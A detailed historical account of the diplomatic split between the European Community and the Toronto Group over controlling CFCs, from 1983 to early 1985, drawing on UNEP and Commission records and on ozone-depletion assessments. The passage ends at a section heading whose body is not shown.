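# The European Community's resistance to CFC controls and the Toronto Group, 1983–1987

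## CFCs, the ozone layer and the controls in place by 1982

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foams. In 1974 two chemists argued that the gases would thin the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments began negotiating over the problem at the United Nations in 1982, and from 1983 to 1987 they were split into two camps. The Toronto Group (Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States), named after the city where its members met, wanted CFCs out of spray cans and later wanted deep cuts. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, with ten member states in 1983 and twelve from 1986, preferred a limit on the capacity of CFC plants that its own producers were far from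 reaching. The two sides settled in September 1987 with the Montreal Protocol, which set the first international limits on CFCs.

In the negotiations, the European Community and the Toronto Group each wanted the rest of the world to adopt the rules they already had at home, as Farmer (2012) points out in the *Manual of European Environmental Policy*. Those rules date from 1978 to 1982, and all of them were based on the prediction that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer.

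### What CFCs were used for

CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂) dominated the CFC trade. They do not burn, are not very toxic, and react with almost nothing, which makes them safe to handle and easy to pack with other products. The fullest picture of the European market is in *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons* (Kendall, Bevington and Crayston, 1978), a consultants' study for the European Commission, the Community's executive.

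Aerosol sprays were by far the largest use of CFCs. A liquefied CFC in the can provides the pressure that expels the contents. Hairsprays, deodorants, perfumes and similar toiletries made up more than half of the cans that European firms filled in 1977. Foam makers used CFCs as blowing agents, the gases that expand the plastic. The gas escapes almost at once from the soft foam in mattresses and car seats but stays trapped for years in the closed cells of rigid insulating foam. Refrigerators and air conditioners circulate CFCs in a sealed loop, but the loop leaks. Kendall and colleagues estimated that about 70 per cent of refrigerant sales replaced gas that had escaped or become contaminated. Solvent use, mainly for cleaning electronic parts, accounted for a small share of CFC-11 and most of a third compound, CFC-113.

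In 1977 sprays accounted for 70 per cent of CFC-11 and CFC-12 sales in the Community but only 38 per cent elsewhere, partly because American spray sales had already fallen sharply. Refrigeration and air conditioning accounted for 9 per cent in the Community and 34 per cent outside it, where car air conditioning in the United States was a major use. The same rule on spray cans would therefore have affected a much larger share of sales in the Community than in the average market outside it.

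### The Molina–Rowland hypothesis

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published their argument in 1974. It starts from the property that made CFCs useful. Because the gases are so stable, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down quickly and rain does not wash them out, so they accumulate and drift slowly up into the stratosphere. There they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to split the molecule and set a chlorine atom free. The atom then attacks ozone in two steps:

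Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone in two steps. The first turns an ozone molecule into ordinary oxygen, and the second frees the chlorine atom to react again. Chlorine is thus a catalyst, and one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction ties it up in a less active compound. Because ozone also forms naturally all the time, chlorine lowers the level at which formation and destruction balance, rather than simply using up a fixed stock.

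CFCs last for decades in the air, so at a constant rate of release the amount of chlorine keeps rising until the stratosphere breaks down CFCs as fast as industry emits them. Modellers therefore quoted a "steady-state" loss, meaning the ozone loss that a constant rate of release would produce after many decades. Annual world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had peaked at about 851,000 tonnes in 1974. Kendall and colleagues counted 8.6 million tonnes in the air at the end of 1977, out of nearly 10 million made up to then.

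Less ozone lets more ultraviolet-B (UV-B), short-wave radiation that damages DNA, reach the ground. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) report *An Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and Its Impact* (1981), each 1 per cent loss of ozone raises the biologically effective dose of UV-B at the ground by between 1.6 and about 3 per cent, with the higher values near the poles. Each 1 per cent rise in that dose eventually increases cases of non-melanoma skin cancer by more than 2 per cent, mainly among light-skinned people. Together, these figures imply that a lasting 1 per cent loss of ozone eventually leads to roughly 3 to 6 per cent more of these cancers.

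The evidence for harms other than nonmelanoma skin cancer was weaker. Experimenters had found that extra UV-B harmed wheat, rice, soybeans and potatoes, along with the eggs and larvae of fish that live near the sea surface. Most of the plant work took place in growth chambers, so the scientists drew no firm conclusions about harvests. They thought UV-B might also contribute to melanoma, the deadlier skin cancer, but could not show that it did.

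### A predicted loss that no one had measured

The Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer (CCOL) produced that assessment. In March 1977, a meeting of experts in Washington adopted UNEP's *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* (1981), a list of research tasks, and asked UNEP to set up a committee to keep track of them. UNEP's Governing Council, made up of the governments that direct its work, set up the committee that May. Representatives came from countries with large research programmes, UN agencies such as the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body that collected the world's CFC production figures. The committee met about once a year, compared results and published a joint assessment. Both sides came to quote its numbers because scientists from both future camps sat on it.

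UNEP's *Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and its Impact* (1980) gives the committee's November 1979 estimate that ozone loss would eventually reach about 15 per cent if CFC releases continued at current rates. By the same models, about 2 per cent should already have been lost. The monitoring network could not detect a man-made trend smaller than 3 to 6 per cent, so observations could not test the prediction. By October 1981 the committee had lowered its estimate of the eventual loss to between 5 and 10 per cent, because laboratories had re-measured some of the reactions that tie up chlorine. It now put the loss to date at under 1 per cent, still too small for instruments to detect.

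Measurements had not shown a significant loss of ozone. Ozone varies a great deal with season, weather and place, and some ground stations had calibration errors of more than 17 per cent. Three statistical studies that the committee reviewed in 1981 found an average increase in total ozone of 1 per cent between 1970 and 1979, with an uncertainty of about 1.5 per cent either way. Two of the research groups working on the question received money from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose *Summary of Recent Research Results* (1981) also reported a rise too small to be statistically significant. The models predicted the largest loss at a height of about 40 kilometres, where ozone should already have fallen by 4 per cent and would eventually fall by about 35 per cent. Records from twelve northern stations showed no significant change at that height between 1970 and 1979, but the committee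 thought the data were too poor to settle the matter.

Japan's Syowa station in Antarctica recorded unusually low ozone in October 1982. According to a later WMO chronology, scientists first heard of the reading at a symposium some time afterwards and took another year to understand what it meant. It played no part in the decisions of the time.

Kendall and colleagues heard two views on what a government should do about a calculated harm that it could not observe. Advocates of early control argued that every tonne released added to a hazard for later generations, that sprays were the largest source, and that most sprays were a convenience with ready substitutes. Their opponents replied that nobody had demonstrated any depletion, and that the predicted pace was slow enough to allow some years of research first. They also feared that a ban on suspicion alone could lead to bans on other harmless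 products. The consultants added that both sides found it easy to support their case by quoting selectively from the same scientific papers.

The weak point in the case for waiting was how long the ozone layer might take to recover. The CCOL warned in 1981 that if governments acted only after they had observed a change in ozone, the effect would probably persist for decades. Opponents of controls could answer that the expected loss over a few years of waiting was tiny, as it was on the committee's own figures, but this answer did not address the loss that would continue afterwards.

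### The bans on spray cans

United States federal agencies proposed a phase-out of CFC propellants in October 1976 and ordered it in March 1978. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October 1978, and the companies that filled the cans had to stop making the sprays on 15 December. From 15 April 1979 nobody could ship remaining stocks between states, though shops could sell what they had. The agencies exempted uses they judged essential, including some inhaled medicines, contraceptive foams, aircraft maintenance products and certain insecticides.

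Much of the fall in American use of CFCs in sprays came before the law took effect. EPA estimated that sprays released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 (about 232,000 tonnes) and about 300 million in 1977, a drop of roughly two-fifths, as bad publicity and cheaper propellants led firms to switch. The usual replacements, propane and butane, are flammable and dissolve some ingredients less well, but Kendall and colleagues concluded from the American experience that industry could convert the great majority of products if it had enough time.

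The ban did not cover foam, refrigeration or solvents. According to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, EPA announced in April 1980 that it intended to freeze all CFC production at 1979 levels, and in October it published an outline of further rules. No freeze had followed by 1982, and the United States would soon argue against a Community limit on production capacity.

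Sweden was the first country to announce a ban on CFC sprays, on 23 January 1978 according to the science site EarthSky. That autumn, Kendall and colleagues gave its start date as 1 January 1979, while EPA gave 30 June 1979. Canada started with a voluntary reduction while it prepared regulations, which Kendall and colleagues expected to cover hairsprays, deodorants and antiperspirants. In comments to UNEP in 1983, the Canadian government referred to its regulation as already adopted and called controls on uses other than sprays premature. Norway also restricted sprays. After December 1979, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a forum of national parliamentarians separate from the Community, listed Norway with the United States, Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands as countries that had taken or were preparing such measures. The Dutch measure that EPA listed in 1978 was only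 a warning label.

Switzerland, which later joined the Toronto Group, had not banned CFCs in sprays. Its government told UNEP that it lacked the legal power to do so and planned to limit them to essential uses once parliament passed a new environmental law. Meanwhile, it pressed industry to use less. Swiss aerosol fillers used 35.1 per cent less CFC in 1980 than in 1977, according to UNEP's *A Review of Government Responses to Governing Council Decision 8/7B and 9/13B* (1982).

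### The Community's two Decisions

The Community took longer to act and chose a different approach. In May 1978 the Council, the body of national ministers that adopts Community law, passed a non-binding resolution asking member states not to let CFC production capacity grow and urging industry to look for alternatives. In October, Kendall and colleagues compared three stronger options: a ban on CFCs in most sprays within three years, the same ban within five, and a 50 per cent cut over three years, followed by a ban if the science still warranted it. They thought three years was rather short for a smooth changeover and five was adequate.

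The Council settled on something milder than any of these. Ministers agreed the terms in December 1979, and a minister's answer in Hansard (1979), the record of the British Parliament, describes them as in line with a report that Britain's own environment department had published in October. The result was Decision 80/372/EEC, the *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment*, which bound member states to do two things:

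- ensure that industry on their territory did not increase its capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12;
- ensure that by 31 December 1981 industry cut the amount of the two gases it put into spray cans by at least 30 per cent from the 1976 level.

The first of these is a production capacity cap, which limits the plant that firms may build but not how much they use existing plant. Ministers needed an agreed way to measure capacity before they could enforce it. The second measure, Decision 82/795/EEC, the *Council Decision of 15 November 1982 on the consolidation of precautionary measures*, defined capacity as a plant's full output over 24 hours multiplied by the number of days a year it could run under normal maintenance. By this definition, the Community's ten producers had a combined capacity of 480,000 tonnes a year, including lines that made the two gases for only part of the year.

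In 1982 Community production, including imports, was 288,979 tonnes, or 60 per cent of the ceiling. Producers could have raised output by two-thirds without breaking the rule, and the spare 191,000 tonnes was more than the Community's spray fillers bought in all of 1976. Farmer calls the 1980 Decision symbolic for this reason, but credits it as the first use of a production limit as a precaution for the environment.

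The 1982 Decision also told member states to work with the Commission on reducing losses from foam, refrigeration and solvents, which amounted to voluntary codes of good practice and a pilot plant to recover gas from foam factories. The Decision added no new limit on sprays. The European Commission (1981) had proposed an article to stop spray use from rising above its 1981 level, but the Council left it out.

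### What happened to CFC sales

Producers had reported their sales to the Commission since 1976, so the effect of the controls can be seen year by year. The figures below, in tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, come from the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1983).

| Sales within the Community | 1976 | 1979 | 1982 | Change, 1976–82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | 176,914 | 136,552 | 111,712 | −36.9% |
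| Foam plastics | 42,154 | 55,788 | 65,627 | +55.7% |
| Refrigeration | 20,773 | 20,300 | 21,245 | +2.3% |
| Solvents and other uses | 4,178 | 6,921 | 8,178 | +95.7% |
| All uses | 244,019 | 219,561 | 206,762 | −15.3% |

CFC use in sprays fell by well over the 30 per cent target. But ministers had chosen 1976 as the base year, and by 1979 use had already fallen by 22.8 per cent. Three-quarters of the required cut had therefore been made before the Council adopted the Decision.

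Sales for other uses grew by about 28,000 tonnes, which offset about 43 per cent of the fall in sprays, and their share of total sales rose from 28 to 46 per cent. The 1982 figures include Greece, which joined the Community in 1981, and the 1976 figures do not, so the true fall in sprays was slightly larger than the table shows and the growth in other uses slightly smaller. In Denmark, spray use almost halved between 1976 and 1979, but total CFC use fell by less than 8 per cent, and foam alone accounted for nearly half of what was left.

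The CCOL reported in 1981 that world production of CFCs had dropped 18 per cent between 1974 and 1980, mostly in the first three years, and that growth in other uses might eventually offset the reduction in sprays. Some of that growth did less immediate harm, because rigid foam and refrigerators hold their CFCs for years. But they release them in the end, and the amount trapped in them was growing.

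Spray cans offered the quickest and cheapest reduction, as the Americans and Scandinavians said, but the table also supports the Community's objection that a rule on sprays would not limit the use of CFCs in foam and solvents, which was growing fast. The Community's own cap did not limit these uses either, as long as the plants had 40 per cent of their capacity to spare.

### UNEP's mandate for a treaty

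UNEP has no power to make law for states, and its Governing Council works by recommendation. In April 1980, a month after the Community's first Decision, the Governing Council recommended that governments significantly reduce their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and that production capacity should not increase, according to the text that UNEP (1981) circulated to the CCOL. Governments did not have to choose between the two approaches or comply with either.

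On 26 May 1981 UNEP's Governing Council decided to start work on a global framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties such as monitoring and research and leaves specific limits to later agreements. The decision, reproduced in UNEP (1981), also referred to technologies to "limit and gradually reduce emissions" of substances that deplete ozone. The Community's member states had sponsored the draft decision, according to the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council decision* (1981).

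Interest elsewhere was patchy. UNEP wrote to all governments in July 1981 asking for data on CFCs. Twenty had replied by the following January, some only to acknowledge the letter. UNEP staff concluded from earlier and later correspondence that several governments had misunderstood the problem. These governments wrote that they did not use CFCs and so "their ozone layer" was in no danger.

The working group of legal and technical experts that was to draft the convention first met in Stockholm on 20 January 1982. Finland, Norway and Sweden brought a complete draft, which UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1985) lists among the papers. The Council had authorised the Commission to negotiate for the Community on 19 January. The Commission had asked for instructions to seek a convention consistent with the policies the Community was developing at home, and to secure the Community's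 right to join the treaty in its own name.

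## 1983: the Nordic proposal, the British reply and the American change of position

Delegations to the treaty talks soon disagreed over how much proof a government needs before it acts. At the Geneva session of December 1982, according to UNEP's *Report of the Working Group* (1983), one delegation wanted the preamble to require "clear scientific and technical evidence". Another objected that existing measures rested on scientific prediction rather than evidence. After a long argument, the first delegation offered to accept "considerations" in place of "evidence". A third wanted governments to need stronger evidence to relax a control than to adopt one.

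### The Nordic draft annex

Finland, Norway and Sweden put a specific control on the table at the next session, in Geneva from 11 to 15 April 1983. Their text, which UNEP later sent to governments as the *Draft Annex Concerning Measures to Control, Limit and Reduce the Use* (1983), had three articles:

- Article 1 required countries to take all appropriate measures to end the use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in spray cans, except for essential uses. Each country would choose its own target date and tell the treaty's secretariat which uses it considered essential.
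- Article 2 required countries to agree on and carry out measures to reduce emissions from foam, refrigeration, solvents and other sectors, using the best practicable technology. It covered all "fully halogenated" CFCs, those with no hydrogen in the molecule, which are the ones stable enough to reach the stratosphere in quantity. Countries would also help developing states to take part.
- Article 3 required each country to report its CFC production, its production capacity and its use of CFCs in spray cans, starting within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

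The draft had no common deadline, no percentages and no list of essential uses. A government could have complied with a distant date and a generous list of exceptions, but it could not have planned to keep CFCs in ordinary hairspray permanently. This restriction would have affected the Community most, since sprays still accounted for 54 per cent of its CFC-11 and CFC-12 sales in 1982.

UNEP's report of the April session (1983) summarises the Swedish expert's case for the draft. Sweden argued that the working group had a duty to develop controls, not only to coordinate research, because the Governing Council's decision to start the talks had mentioned limiting emissions. Scientists generally agreed that the calculations showed depletion, even if the percentage changed from time to time. The calculations assumed that emissions would stay at present levels, but they might rise considerably.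 Growth in foam, refrigeration and solvents could cancel what governments had gained on sprays, and substitutes in those sectors would take a long time to find. The sponsors had deliberately left "essential" undefined to give each country room to interpret it.

Many experts welcomed the draft as a basis for discussion but thought it belonged in a protocol rather than an annex. Under the draft convention, annexes were an integral part of the treaty, so any country that joined would also have accepted the spray-can rule. A protocol is a separate agreement that a country can decline. Some experts did not want to discuss controls until the convention was complete. One said that current knowledge did not justify regulation, and another urged caution because the depletion estimates kept changing. A further concern was that manufacturers might replace CFCs with something worse. Britain went further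 and questioned whether the convention needed any annexes.

### The written replies

UNEP wrote to governments on 14 July 1983 asking for comments. Seventeen governments, the European Commission and the UN's regional commission for Latin America replied. France and West Germany did not. The table shows how nine of the governments responded to the two articles on controls. It draws on UNEP's compilation of comments on the *Draft Annex* (1983) and its later additions.

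| Government | Date of reply | Article 1: end spray-can use | Article 2: limit other emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 12 August | Rejected | Rejected |
| Britain | 15 August | Rejected | Rejected |
| New Zealand | 18 August | Broadly accepted | Doubted its value |
| Netherlands | 22 August | Wanted gradual reduction instead | Wanted a code of conduct |
| Belgium | 8 September | Rejected as going too far | Accepted |
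| Denmark | 14 September | Accepted | Accepted |
| Switzerland | 15 September | Accepted with looser wording | Accepted with looser wording |
| Canada | 16 September | Accepted if countries could choose their method | Rejected as premature |
| United States | 13 October | Accepted in aim, wanted more detail | Rejected |

Britain sent the most hostile reply. The government called the Nordic proposal "unnecessary and unsound", said that the scientific committee's latest, lower estimate of ozone loss strengthened this view, and described some of the details as "undesirable or nonsensical". It hoped the sponsors would withdraw the text so that the October session could concentrate on the framework convention. It said that any protocol should go no further than the Community, which it described as having agreed on "a temporary reduction of production subject to review". In fact, the Community's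 Decisions had required a reduction only in the use of CFCs in sprays, not in production.

Japan argued that it was wrong to impose legal obligations because science had not yet established that the ozone layer was changing, which substances were responsible or how they destroyed ozone. This was a stricter standard than Britain's, because instruments could not yet have detected a loss of the size that the models predicted. Italy objected on procedural grounds, arguing that any regulation of CFCs should come in a separate legal instrument after governments had signed the convention.

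Belgium's objection was more practical. If each country drew up its own list of essential uses, the lists would differ and distort trade, since a firm in a strict country could lose a product that its competitor across the border went on making. The Nordic draft did not solve this problem, because it let each country decide which uses were essential, which also made it easy to accept. Belgium was content with Article 2, which resembled the Commission's voluntary codes of practice.

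The European Commission replied on 20 September. It listed the Community's measures and, according to UNEP's text of the reply (1983), quoted its review's conclusion that the evidence called for "no change in the policy of precautionary measures". The 1982 Decision had required the Community to carry out that review by mid-1983, and the Council of ministers had endorsed the result. In the review, the Commission had suggested that the next full re-examination could take place by the end of 1985.

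Some member states did not share this view. Denmark, which was bound by the same two Decisions, called the Nordic proposal "a very good one" with a proper balance of precautions. The Dutch wanted softer verbs but did not dispute the proposal's direction. Wardle, Kerr and McElroy recount in a history for Environment Canada that the Community had rejected Dutch and later German proposals to restrict CFCs before it settled on the 30 per cent cut.

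The Nordic countries' future partners also had difficulties with the text. Canada had banned CFCs in selected spray products rather than in all inessential ones, so a few minor uses, such as cooking-oil sprays, were still legal there. It could not have complied with Article 1 without declaring these uses essential, so it asked for a choice between the two methods. It said it could not sign anything containing Article 2, which would require changes to its domestic rules that it did not think justified. Canadian law also protected company data, so Canada proposed that an independent body receive the figures and publish only world totals.

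Switzerland wanted each country to decide where CFC sprays were justified, but it also wanted the protocol to bind every country that joined the convention. New Zealand knew of no practical way to capture the CFCs in foam or in scrapped refrigerators. Madagascar had no objection. Thailand's environment board agreed with the draft and said Thailand had banned the import, manufacture and sale of CFC sprays in October 1981.

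Belgium and Canada gave opposite answers because each accepted the article that matched what it already did and refused the one that would have required new rules at home. Denmark is the clearest exception. It had only the Community's partial limit on sprays but was willing to accept both articles.

### Why the estimate of ozone loss fell

Britain and the Commission relied on the work of the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer (CCOL) and reported it correctly. The committee met in Geneva from 5 to 11 April 1983, finishing on the day the working group's session began. It estimated that continued releases of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at current rates would eventually reduce the total ozone column (all the ozone above a point on the ground) by 3 to 5 per cent. Its estimate had been 5 to 10 per cent in 1981 and about 15 per cent in 1979.

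Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who had chaired the negotiators' technical working group, gave a slightly higher starting point when he briefed them in October 1984. According to UNEP's report of that session (1984), he said the prediction about five years earlier had been 18 per cent, assuming production held at 1977 rates and all other gases constant. For the same hypothetical case, the models now gave 3 to 5 per cent because scientists understood the chemistry better.

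Modellers had also begun to include other gases. Carbon dioxide and methane tend to increase total ozone, while nitrous oxide and chlorine reduce it. With all of them rising, the models predicted little change in total ozone over the next few decades. This was a serious argument for waiting. Two assessments in a row had lowered the expected damage, and a government that had regulated in 1979 would have relied on an estimate that scientists had since abandoned.

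But the 3 to 5 per cent applied only if emissions never grew. Watson told the negotiators that if the other gases kept rising at their current rates, growth in CFC emissions of 3 per cent a year would reduce the ozone column by 3.5 per cent by 2050. Sustained growth above that rate could cause non-linear depletion, in which ozone loss speeds up sharply once chlorine passes a threshold. Nitrogen compounds in the stratosphere hold much of the chlorine in inactive forms, but this buffer runs out as the amount of chlorine approaches the amount of nitrogen compounds. If methane and nitrous oxide stayed constant, the models gave a loss of more than 10 per cent once chlorine reached 15 to 20 parts per billion.

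Delegates heard this a year after writing their replies, so the British could not have considered it in August 1983. But they could have considered the simpler point Sweden made in April, that emissions might increase. Sales for foam and solvents were still rising, although the fall in world production after 1974 made constant emissions look like a reasonable assumption.

The column figure also understated the change in the ozone layer, because the models predicted a loss above about 30 kilometres that was partly offset by a gain lower down. Ultraviolet light at the ground depends mainly on the total amount of ozone, but the climate also depends on its altitude. The Commission's review mentioned this "substantial redistribution" and its possible effects on climate shortly before concluding that policy need not change.

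By UNEP's 1981 figures for ultraviolet exposure, even a 3 to 5 per cent loss of ozone would eventually lead to roughly 10 to 30 per cent more cases of non-melanoma skin cancer.

The speed of the revisions was a reason for caution. The 1979 estimate lay well outside the committee's 1981 range, and the 1981 and 1983 ranges met only at 5 per cent, so the published ranges had understated the scientists' uncertainty. Watson said that newly recognised reactions could still change the predictions significantly, and the next change might be upward. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, cited the same history in a March 1985 speech, *Facing a Distant Threat*. He said that near-doomsday scenarios had given way to optimistic ones and that a doomsday theory had then returned, and he saw no excuse for complacency in this.

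### The American reply

The United States still sounded cautious in April 1983. A paper from that month, *The Present Position of the Environmental Protection Agency of the USA*, noted that total ozone had probably increased slightly over the previous several years and that any policy had to recognise the need for more research and monitoring.

On 13 October, four days before the next session, the United States took a different position. According to UNEP's text of the American reply (1983), the government admitted that much uncertainty remained but found "significant cause for concern". It cited the effects of ultraviolet light on health and the environment, and the effect on climate of CFCs, which are greenhouse gases. It thought it prudent to reduce emissions where this was cheapest. Most non-essential sprays had substitutes, and the United States had found its own 1978 ban cost-effective,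 so sprays were "a reasonable first step". It therefore wanted a protocol on non-essential aerosol uses as an integral part of the convention.

The Americans considered Article 1 too vague to work as law and asked for provisions on timing, reporting and technical help. They also proposed letting a country keep some of its inessential CFC sprays if it cut other CFC uses enough to reduce total emissions by at least as much as a complete spray ban would. This could have been easier for a country with a large foam industry and cheap ways of cutting its emissions. The Americans rejected Article 2, saying that compulsory international controls on non-aerosol uses would be inappropriate at that time.

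Two explanations for the change stand out. One is new leadership at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, writes that President Reagan appointed Anne Gorsuch to run the agency as part of a campaign against environmental regulation. The administration did not deny scientific findings but stressed the uncertainties, which encouraged delay. Gorsuch left in March 1983, and William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head, returned to run it in May. Militello argues that government experts regained influence there after Gorsuch left. He gives this as one reason the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and does not apply it to the change in October 1983, but the dates fit.

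The other explanation is cost. American firms had already paid to convert their spray products, so a worldwide ban would have cost them almost nothing more, while European firms would have had to start paying. Militello adds that the Community had become the world's leading CFC producer after the American ban, and that Britain, France and Italy used CFCs in goods they exported. The American reply is consistent with this explanation, because Washington supported the article it already complied with and rejected the one that would have required new rules for its own foam and refrigeration industries.

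The United States limited its new policy to spray cans because American industry had already paid to convert them from CFCs by the end of 1978. The conversion does not explain the timing of the change, since the government was still stressing research in April 1983. The policy changed when it did because EPA had new leadership.

### The October session in Geneva

The working group met again from 17 to 21 October 1983, and both sides gave ground on the legal form. Sweden announced that the sponsors would let the group discuss their text as a protocol. Britain withdrew its general reservation, according to UNEP's report of the October session (1983). It accepted annexes as long as they dealt only with scientific and technical matters, and agreed that the convention should provide for protocols. If the spray-can rule went into a separate protocol, Britain could join the convention without accepting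 any limits on CFCs.

The Nordic countries also brought a new draft, having consulted experts from 19 countries. It distinguished between significant and non-significant uses of CFCs, which helped countries like Canada that still had a few minor CFC products on the market. An article on non-aerosol uses was no longer mandatory, which partly met the American and Canadian objections. The United States confirmed its support for a protocol on inessential sprays.

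Several experts wanted work on the protocol to proceed alongside the convention, so that governments could adopt both together. Others replied that this would delay the convention and that signing one should not depend on signing the other. The chairman, Willem Kakebeeke of the Netherlands, pointed out that the group's mandate included protocols and set no order of work. France still objected to any examination of the draft at that session and reserved its position on whether the group was competent to consider it. Most speakers were willing to give the draft a preliminary look, though some insisted that this should have no legal or procedural consequences.

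The group made more progress on the convention, agreeing on a text for the article on general obligations. An added sentence required countries to apply the article on the basis of "relevant scientific and technical considerations". The word "considerations", which came from the compromise offered in December 1982, allowed governments to act on a prediction but did not oblige them to.

### The formation of the Toronto Group

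The Toronto Group took its name from an informal negotiating meeting hosted by Canada, as Haas (1992) explains in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*. The working group itself never met in Toronto. UNEP lists its sessions between December 1982 and January 1985 as taking place in Geneva and Vienna.

The date of the Toronto Group's formation is less certain. ACER's *Montreal Protocol*, a short Canadian history, includes "Toronto 1983" in a list of meetings that built the agreement. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student paper from Central College in Iowa, draws on the memoir of the American negotiator Richard Benedick and dates a joint proposal by the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland to the same year. The negotiating papers do not support a joint proposal in 1983. The April draft came from Finland, Norway and Sweden alone, and Canada, Switzerland and the United States each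 sent separate comments asking for changes. Delegates were still working through the Nordic draft in January 1984, according to UNEP's report of the Vienna session (1984). The first text with Canadian and American sponsors appeared in October 1984. The six governments were converging by the autumn of 1983, but they probably did not work as a group until 1984.

The group's membership is clearer, except in the case of Switzerland. It is usually listed as one of the six governments and had called for a CFC protocol since April 1983, but it did not sponsor the October 1984 draft. Denmark, a Nordic country, had accepted both control articles, but it belonged to the Community and did not join. The United States and Canada, the largest members, would not accept compulsory limits on foam, refrigeration or solvents, so the group's common programme began with spray cans alone.

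## 1984 to March 1985: an aerosol ban against a production capacity cap

When the working group met in Vienna from 16 to 20 January 1984, its members had not yet agreed on whether they wanted a CFC protocol. According to UNEP's report of the session, a large number of experts asked for a general debate on whether the convention needed protocols. Others replied that earlier meetings had exhausted the subject, and the group went through the draft protocol article by article. One expert took no part because she thought protocols should wait for research. Another objected to the term "phase out", and a colleague suggested "gradually reduce". In May, UNEP's Governing Council told the group to finish the convention and keep working on a "possible" CFC protocol. By January 1985 the group had two rival texts. The Toronto Group's text dealt mainly with spray cans, and the Community's with the capacity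 of CFC plants.

### The October 1984 assessment

The Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer (CCOL) met again the week before the working group's session of 22 to 26 October 1984. Robert Watson of NASA presented the new assessment to the negotiators, and UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on Its Work* (1984) lists his points.

Total ozone had shown no trend between 1970 and 1980. The models also predicted none for those years once they included the rise in carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, so the measurements neither contradicted nor confirmed the theory. But between 32 and 40 kilometres up, instruments had recorded a statistically meaningful decrease over the decade, as the models predicted. Three years earlier the committee had found no significant change at about that height. Watson warned that both the observations and the calculations were uncertain.

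CFC-11 and CFC-12 break down so slowly that they were building up in the atmosphere by more than 5 per cent a year, even though industry was making less of them than in 1974.

Future ozone loss depended on growth in CFC production. On Watson's figures, if the other gases kept rising, CFC emissions would have to grow by 3 per cent a year to cause a 3.5 per cent loss by 2050. Faster growth could cause non-linear depletion, which some called the "chlorine catastrophe". Growth of 3 per cent a year doubles production every 23 years and would multiply it by seven between 1984 and 2050.

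The Community's expert argued that a 3.5 per cent loss would require a sevenfold increase in production, and that the Community's plants could never raise their output by more than a factor of 1.5. By his reasoning, only unlimited growth was dangerous, and a production capacity cap would prevent it. In January 1985 he told the group that the committee's latest report largely supported the Community's approach.

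The American expert drew the opposite conclusion from the same result, arguing that governments that waited for certainty might find out too late if the loss became "rapid and precipitous" once chlorine reached a critical level and no short-term action could reverse it.

Some delegates opposed any protocol and cited the assessment's uncertainties, and one said the evidence was too weak to single out CFCs. Another expert saw a weakness in the Community's reading because the low estimates of ozone loss assumed that methane would keep rising, and scientists had only six or seven years of methane measurements. If methane levelled off, it would offset less of the damage from chlorine.

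### The two texts

At the October session, Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States submitted a joint draft protocol. The Netherlands and the Community each offered an alternative to the draft's article on controls. By the next session, from 21 to 25 January 1985, the joint proposal had six sponsors. The sixth was almost certainly Switzerland, the only usual member of the Toronto Group missing from the October list. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) prints both control articles side by side.

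The Toronto Group's article, known as the multi-option proposal, required each country to choose one of four sets of controls. The deadlines ran from the day the protocol took effect for that country, and the baseline was the country's highest annual CFC use before that date.

- **Option 1:** cut aerosol use to 60 per cent of the peak within two years and to 20 per cent within four. Within six years, the 20 per cent limit would cover use and exports together.
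- **Option 2:** prohibit all aerosol use within four years, except for uses the country itself considered essential, and prohibit exports on the same terms within six.
- **Option 3:** cut aerosol use to 60 per cent of the peak within two years and to 30 per cent within four, extend the 30 per cent limit to exports within six, and not let total CFC production capacity rise above its level when the protocol took effect.
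- **Option 4:** cut total CFC use, for all purposes, to 80 per cent of the peak within four years.

The Community proposed a single package for everyone:

- Industry would not increase its capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12.
- Each country would cut its use of the two gases in aerosols by at least 30 per cent from the 1976 level within two years.
- Countries would cooperate to reduce losses of CFCs from foam, refrigeration and solvents, and to develop the best practicable technology for doing so.
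- The cap and the aerosol cut would not apply to developing countries to the extent that they used only CFC-11 and CFC-12, for purposes they deemed vital.

The cap and the 30 per cent cut repeated the Community's own Decision of 1980. The Toronto Group's text covered all fully halogenated CFCs, including the solvent CFC-113, while the Community's limits covered two gases. Both texts allowed countries to adopt stricter domestic rules and shared an article requiring regular reviews of the controls in light of new science.

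Option 3 also contained a production capacity cap. A government that accepted the Community's reasoning about long-term growth could therefore have chosen Option 3, but it would have had to cut aerosol use by 70 per cent instead of 30.

### What a ban and a cap would each have done

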